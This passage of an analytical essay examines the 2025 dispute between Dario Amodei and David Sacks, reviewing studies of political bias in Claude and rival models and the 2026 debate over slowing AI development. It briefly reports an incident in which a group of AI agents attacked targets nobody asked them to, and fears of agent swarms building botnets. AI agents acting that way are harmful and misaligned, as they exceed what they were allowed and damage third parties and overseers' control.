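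The order requires agencies to write these principles into new contracts. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for taking the model out of service. A company can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it mattered most for civilian agencies. Anthropic was then offering Claude to those agencies for $1.

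Officials had until 20 November 2025, a month after Amodei's statement, to issue detailed guidance. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that the order's definition of bias favours the government's own position on disputes such as DEI. A model could therefore treat both parties alike and still not seem neutral to an official. But the order only forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, so an unintended slant, which Amodei thought no developer could fully prevent, would arguably not violate it.

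### The Manhattan Institute ranking

Amodei's first source was a January 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 conversational models using four measures:

1. **Vocabulary.** He collected 1,000 two-word phrases favoured by Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 favoured by Republicans, such as "southern border". He then measured which party's usage each model's writing resembled more.
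2. **Policy advice.** Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
3. **Attitudes to public figures.** Each model wrote 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini labelled them positive, neutral or negative.
4. **Questionnaires.** Each model took three political-orientation tests ten times.

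The four measures use different scales, so Rozado converted each result into a z-score, which is the model's score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). For example, if the average for policy advice is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a model that scores −0.4 has a z-score of +1. He then averaged each model's four z-scores and ranked the models by that average.

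| Rank out of 20, least biased first | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grok Beta | xAI |
| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 8 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| 13 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic |
| 14 | Llama 3 70B | Meta |
| 17 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| 19 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google |

Amodei wrote that this study found Anthropic's main model less biased than models from "most of the other major providers". That is right for the companies' main models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked behind Grok but ahead of its counterparts from Meta, OpenAI and Google. But if each company is judged by its best-ranked model, the claim is wrong, because Anthropic beats OpenAI but loses to Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. A small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2b, ranked first, and small models from Mistral, Meta and Hugging Face also beat Claude. Comparing main models is fairer because far more people use them,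 but the result is less one-sided than Amodei's sentence suggests.

An average of z-scores only ranks models against each other, so it can't show that any of them is neutral. On the separate measures, every conversational model sounded more like Democrats than Republicans and gave mostly left-leaning policy advice. Rozado described even the six best-ranked models, including Claude, as tilting moderately to the left.

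The vocabulary measure may exaggerate that tilt. Rozado acknowledged that Democratic phrases such as "minimum wage" might be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". He tested the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and its results had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias, so it does track political bias to some extent. He also warned that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

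### The Stanford survey

Amodei's second source, from May 2025, relied on people's judgments. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models and asked them to compare answers head to head for partisan slant. The participants made 180,126 evaluations, 18 per person, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

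One of the questions was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw that answer as left-leaning, as they did nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans about the direction of the slant but thought it was milder.

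*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. Respondents' ratings of Google and DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* placed Anthropic "somewhere in the middle", along with xAI and DeepSeek. Its results may differ from Harrison's because it compared individual models, whereas Harrison reported company averages.

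Amodei wrote that the data gave "no reason to single out Anthropic" because people had rated many other companies' models as more biased. The survey supports his conclusion, and OpenAI's and xAI's results make his claim about other companies plausible. The survey does not support a claim that Anthropic's models are neutral, since Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models.

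The survey measured how readers perceived the answers, and readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing questions that depend mainly on values. Hall told Harrison that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that some facts or principles may matter more than appearing neutral.

### Why tests disagree

Questionnaires are the easiest test to run, but they force a model to pick from fixed answers, which users rarely do. OpenAI has criticised them for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. Rozado shared this doubt, so he used them for only a quarter of his index. If a model refuses to choose, the researcher also has to decide whether to count the refusal as neutrality or as a missing answer.

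Whether models appear left-leaning or centrist can also depend on the questions they are asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models two sets of Swiss political questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models came out closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens. On proposals from national referendums, they moved towards two parties nearer the centre, and their agreement with the left fell sharply. The paper's explanation is that models may endorse progressive principles in the abstract but withdraw that support once a question includes costs and counterarguments.

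Researchers disagree about how much the wording of prompts matters. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which tested a GPT and a Grok model, argues that how researchers construct prompts can distort the political stance they measure. But in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reported a test in which 16 leading models took the same political quiz dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions barely changed the results, and 15 of the models stayed on the left. Both findings could be right, because a fixed-answer quiz gives a model less room to respond to phrasing than an open request for an essay.

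There is also no agreed definition of a neutral answer. It could mean giving both sides equal space, taking a position midway between the parties, or reporting the evidence even when it favours one side. A model that gives both sides equal space but chooses the Democratic policy whenever it is asked to choose would be neutral by the first definition and biased by the second. Reporting the evidence can conflict with both of those definitions, and Trump's order requires truth and neutrality without explaining what a model should do when they conflict. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it.

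### Anthropic's own test

On 13 November 2025, three weeks after Amodei's statement and a week before the deadline for the federal guidance, Anthropic published its own test for political bias. Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting results from a manual version of the test since February 2025, including in the system cards Amodei cited for its newest models.

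Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. Each pair approached the same topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it failed on even-handedness. The researchers also counted how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

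| Model | Developer | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | Less than 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | Less than 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | 31% | 9% |

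Anthropic regarded the differences among the top four models as too small to matter. The test's obvious weakness is that Anthropic designed it, trained Claude to behave in the way it rewards, and had Claude grade the responses. The researchers tried to address the last problem by using other graders as well. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

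That agreement offers limited reassurance, since two AI models could share a blind spot. Hall had warned that AI could not yet accurately predict how people would perceive an answer. The graders also differed about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was too vague to be useful, while Claude failed it for unequal quality. Llama's very low score is therefore partly due to Claude's stricter standard.

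Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had found that a simple instruction to be neutral makes answers look less slanted, so the prompt probably helped Claude against GPT-5. Gemini still scored highest without one. Businesses that build on Claude can replace Anthropic's instructions with their own, so the scores describe Anthropic's own app better than they describe other products that use the model.

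Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that put Google and Musk's company slightly ahead of it, and for releasing the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. But the main score measures only one kind of neutrality, which is whether a model puts equal effort into opposite requests. Although the test included some requests for the model's opinion, that score would not show which side a model favours when it has to choose.

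Newer models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company also said it was working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversation and free expression. OpenAI's tests of its own products also produced favourable results. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, presumably largely because few conversations are about politics.

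### Independent tests of 2026 models

The most useful recent comparison that includes Claude comes from Sweden. Before the autumn 2026 parliamentary election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as arguments, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. They compared the positions in the resulting texts, about 148,000 in all, with those of the Swedish parties. Five of the models, including Claude, usually landed near the middle and favoured no single party, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The sixth, Grok, differed sharply on migration, crime and gender.

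*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) also measured how closely each model's ordering of the issues matched the others', with 1 being a perfect match. Claude and Gemini matched the others most closely, averaging 0.82 each, while GPT averaged 0.77 and Grok 0.63. GPT differed from the rest mainly because it gave neutral or hedged answers more often.

The political center in Sweden differs from the center in the United States, so the study can't show that Claude would seem neutral to an American voter. The five models other than Grok also gave similar support to two opposing proposals. On a scale where +2 meant full support, they averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's existing gender recognition law. The models may have tended to argue for whatever proposal the user presented, which would make them look balanced even though they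 hadn't weighed the proposals.

GPT's results were very different in a blunter test in October 2026. Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface and that ChatGPT users would see something else. Even so, the result suggests that a model that writes balanced essays can still have a consistent preference. The test did not include Claude, so it doesn't show whether Claude has one.

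Another study, by Forum AI, did include Claude, along with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure is poor evidence about political bias, because an answer with a wrong date and no political slant would also count as a failure.

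These results can go out of date quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Between the two tests, Grok's average stance score at the third exchange with a user presented as strongly liberal fell from 9.2 to 3.9. The Claude models in Amodei's two sources were already several releases old when he cited them.

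### Was Claude unique, and was it neutral?

The evidence for Amodei's narrow claim is strong, and other research from the time supports it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that when the software-testing company Promptfoo ran leading models through 2,500 political statements in 2025, all of them scored left of centre and Claude Opus 4 was closest to neutral. The same paper describes a less favourable study from 2024, in which Claude and ChatGPT both showed liberal tendencies while Gemini was centrist. Grok is the model most likely to have stood out since then, but results conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that put it with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model among eight.

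Both sources Amodei chose contradict the broader claim that Claude was neutral, though he did not quite make that claim and wrote instead of "rapid progress towards our goal of political neutrality". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* calls Claude "representative" of the left-of-centre pattern among leading models. If Sacks meant only that Claude leans somewhat left, he had the stronger case on American politics, though he could have said the same of nearly every competitor.

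Sacks also alleged an agenda, but a slant shared by so many companies is weak evidence of one company's plan. Rozado found a mild leftward lean even in base models, which developers have trained on web text but not yet taught to hold a conversation, and a stronger lean in the finished products. He thought later training might amplify the lean unintentionally, for instance if the people rating answers brought their own assumptions. However, he also warned that base models are hard to measure because they often write incoherently. Sacks's other complaint was that state laws would force diversity requirements on developers, but SB 53 contains none.

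## How was the exchange received, and did it change anything?

Most reporters took Amodei's statement as a message to the White House, and few examined whether he had answered the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks kept making the charge. Eleven months later the two men were arguing about whether AI companies should slow down, and by then Elon Musk and OpenAI had both moved closer to Amodei's position.

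### The response in October 2025

News organisations mostly repeated Amodei's own emphasis. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) opened with his rejection of "inaccurate claims" and followed it immediately with his list of agreements with the administration. CNBC's report, which Newsio (2025) reposted, presented the statement as a denial that Anthropic was "woke". Nextgov described Anthropic as wanting to work with the administration and wanting a national standard for AI. Nolan treated the quarrel as a sign of a growing rift in Silicon Valley.

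404 Media gave the harshest reading. It wrote that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump" and found most of his positions too obvious for the head of an American AI company to need to state. It also complained that he never explained why he was stating them. The article's complaint that he dodged the quarrel is fair, but its charge that he conceded too much is weaker, because he had kept his positions on state laws and chip exports.

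Neither Nolan nor 404 Media quoted a reply from Sacks to the statement. The Sacks posts they cited all came before it, and the White House did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment. Sacks's argument with Reid Hoffman had already broken down, with Hoffman telling Sacks he obviously hadn't read the post he was attacking. By November Sacks was talking about regulatory capture again on Andreessen's podcast, so the statement had evidently not persuaded him.

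The fuller reports also contain no reaction to the statement from startup founders, members of Congress or AI safety advocates. The only investor in Nolan's article was Hoffman, who had spoken before Amodei published. Founders' reactions would have been useful, since Sacks and Amodei both claimed to care about their interests.

### Sacks in September 2026

Two months before the quarrel, Sacks was optimistic about competition in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected open-source models to keep any one company from gaining a monopoly, and startups to turn general-purpose models into specialised products. In September 2026, he described a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, arguing in an interview summarised by Wallstreetcn that the two companies led in market share, revenue growth and model ability.

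This change strengthens his accusation, because two dominant companies have more to gain from keeping others out than one company among many does. But it weakens his forecast that AI would develop safely, which he had based partly on competition. He did not become more worried when he thought competition had weakened. Calling the market a duopoly also leaves out Google, which sells frontier models.

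The day after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, because they were the frontier. He wrote that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks refused two concessions in return. He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed any approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, Amodei's suggested outside evaluator.

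Sacks gave two interviews on 14 September. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News, which summed up his position in its headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told Bloomberg that making a safe product was a company's basic duty and that the AI companies seemed to be bargaining with the government over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that developers should face lawsuits if they release unsafe technology.

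In the Bloomberg interview, which Phoenix reported, Sacks also made his largest concession. He was willing to accept American standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Illinois had enacted much the same requirements two months earlier with Anthropic's support, although Sacks wanted national rules. If Mowshowitz is right that Sacks had praised SB 53 in 2025 as a model for a federal law, his position had changed less than it seemed.

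Two days later, Sacks said at a Politico event that new regulation was not needed (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*). That is hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg interview, unless he does not count disclosure and audits as regulation.

At the same event, Sacks blamed public alarm on advocacy campaigns and media coverage. Some of that alarm had followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who said that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. It would have been strange for Anthropic to arrange this while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's remark is also modest evidence that the company's staff believe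 its warnings, since he was explaining why he had left.

### Do companies need permission to slow down?

Sacks's argument is appealing because no law forces Anthropic to train a stronger model. Bolt (2026) took up the argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, written for the conservative site Townhall.

The usual answer is that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had applied the idea to them in July. The table shows how it works for two companies.

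| | The rival slows down | The rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | Both keep their customers, and safety work catches up | The company loses customers |
| **The company keeps racing** | The company gains customers | Both keep their customers, and safety work falls behind |

Whatever the rival does, the company ends up with more customers if it races. The rival is in the same position, so both race, even if both would rather slow down together.

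Sacks proposed that the companies agree among themselves. But either company could secretly break a private agreement, which would not bind Google, SpaceX or Chinese developers anyway. Antitrust law might also forbid it. American courts are fairly lenient towards competitors who set common safety standards, but much stricter towards those who agree to hold back what they produce. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers could not justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. Amodei therefore had some reason to ask for legal protection, although a company that wanted a cartel would ask for the same thing.

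Anthropic's own conduct gives Sacks some support. PC Gamer reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked suitable safeguards for a more powerful model. In its headline, PC Gamer gave the reason that pausing was pointless while everyone else was "blazing ahead". Then in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a law or an agreement. So a company can slow down a little by itself, but Amodei was hoping to gain a year or two, which would be a much greater sacrifice for one company to make alone.

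Sacks wanted liability to take the place of regulation. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. This works well enough for ordinary defects, but less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company would go bankrupt before it had paid. Constantin reported that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software sold on its own as a product under strict liability, which will make claims easier because victims will not have to prove the maker was careless. Sacks and Amodei had fairly similar views on liability, since Amodei also opposed any weakening of it in his November essay.

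### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei changed more than Sacks, at least in what he was willing to say publicly. His October 2025 statement had left out AI's risks, but on 13 September 2026 he told CBS News, "We need to slow down." The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* also quoted him as saying that the industry had "lied" about those risks for too long.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei explained why he had rejected a pause in 2023. The models of that time, he wrote, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so developers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He wrote that researchers could learn a great deal from the newer models about what goes wrong.

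He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and in the Hugging Face break-in he had seen a large group of agents attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

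Neither reason had anything to do with Sacks. Amodei mentioned the old accusations only in passing, writing that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this got it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He also disagreed with people who want to stop AI, writing in his second essay that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

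Anthropic had been moving in this direction since June, when Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Greek newspaper To Vima noted that the company had just finished raising money, but, as with earlier warnings, the timing proves little.

By this time, suspicion of Anthropic's motives had spread well beyond Sacks and his allies. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karpf wanted society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, and he wanted government to regulate the industry. Sacks, by contrast, wanted to leave safety to the same companies he accused of manipulating the public.

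### The White House and Congress

Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. On 14 September he called the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, which it had "in spades". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at an event, and complained that the push for a slowdown was political.

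His administration was nevertheless much more involved in AI than it had been in October 2025. His executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of a third.

Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, blamed Anthropic for this in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He quoted a Trump administration official who had told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. The official called Anthropic's people "politically naive".

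Anthropic's warnings probably made officials more willing to act. But the government also had a more direct reason, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown a real jump in hacking ability that spring. If Anthropic had been trying to capture its regulator, it failed, because the government's first forceful act was to take Anthropic's best products off the market.

The same month Trump was talking about a hoax, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei likes to present the administration as agreeing with him, as he did in October 2025, so his description calls for some caution. Still, the hotline shows that the White House was more concerned about serious accidents than Trump's words suggested.

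Vice President Vance, whom Amodei had quoted warmly, moved no closer to Amodei's position. He complained that AI companies were asking to be regulated, according to the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris in February 2025.

Republicans in Congress had moved further than the president. In 2025 the House passed the moratorium with no federal standard attached. Phoenix reported that by September 2026 members of both parties were moving towards transparency and audit standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors.

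Senator Bernie Sanders and some Democrats wanted much more. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, which Sanders defended by saying it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced". Representative Ted Lieu asked Republicans to take up his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to include a way to shut down or suspend their models. TheWrap reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Sanders and Casar bill a "profound mistake" that would make America lose its competitiveness.

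The exchange of October 2025 probably didn't cause any of this. The break-in at Hugging Face, the new models' hacking abilities and voters' worries about AI before an approaching election all gave politicians stronger reasons to act.

### OpenAI and Musk change their positions

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied for preemption in 2025, but in 2026 it endorsed the Illinois audit law. It may have concluded that, with Congress deadlocked, it was better off with state laws that resembled one another. The Hugging Face break-in in July cannot explain the endorsement, because the legislature had already passed the law in May.

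The break-in seems to have changed what Sam Altman said about the speed of development. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. Axios reported that he later told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported his support alongside a petition by employees. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the petition, compared AI that rapidly improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

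In early September Jakub Pachocki, also of OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory had made its models safe enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) saw a consensus forming in the industry, "even at its heights". This was six days before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI's staff were not simply following him.

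OpenAI still disagreed with Anthropic on some issues. It opposed the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supported, and its president, Greg Brockman, continued to back Leading the Future, the super PAC that fights state AI laws.

Musk's change was more surprising. In October 2025 he had replied "Indeed" when Sacks mocked Hoffman's praise of Anthropic. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Sacks opposed. But Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, so he was returning to an old opinion. His company also stood to benefit, because a slowdown would give it time to catch up with Anthropic.

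### Did the quarrel hurt Anthropic's business?

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of damage in the months after Sacks's attack. The table uses the annualized revenue from Amodei's statement and later Bloomberg figures that Fortune cited. The growth rates are averages calculated from those figures.

| Month | Annualized revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 billion | – |
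| October 2025 | $7 billion | 24% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 31% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | 11% |

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the seven months after the quarrel than in the nine months before it. Growth slowed that summer, but the company was much larger by then and had been without its two best models for part of June. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row. Even Sacks counted Anthropic as one of the two winners when he complained of a duopoly.

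The exchange does not seem to have deterred investors either. They had valued Anthropic at $61 billion in mid-2025, and by October 2026 the combined stakes of its seven co-founders alone were worth about $98 billion.

None of this shows whether the quarrel hurt Anthropic, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. Businesses everywhere were buying more AI at the time, and Anthropic's models were improving. If Sacks's attack had cost the company 5% of its sales, a ninefold rise in revenue over ten months would have hidden the loss. The publicity could also have won customers who liked that Anthropic stood up to the White House, and the revenue figures would not show that either.

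To test whether the quarrel scared customers away, one could compare Anthropic's sales to companies that depend on government contracts with its sales to companies that do not. This would be a better test than comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which earns more of its money from consumers and released different products at different times. If the quarrel did scare customers away, the companies that depend on government contracts should have bought less from October 2025 onwards. But the comparison would cover only four months, because the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gave those same customers a much stronger reason to leave.
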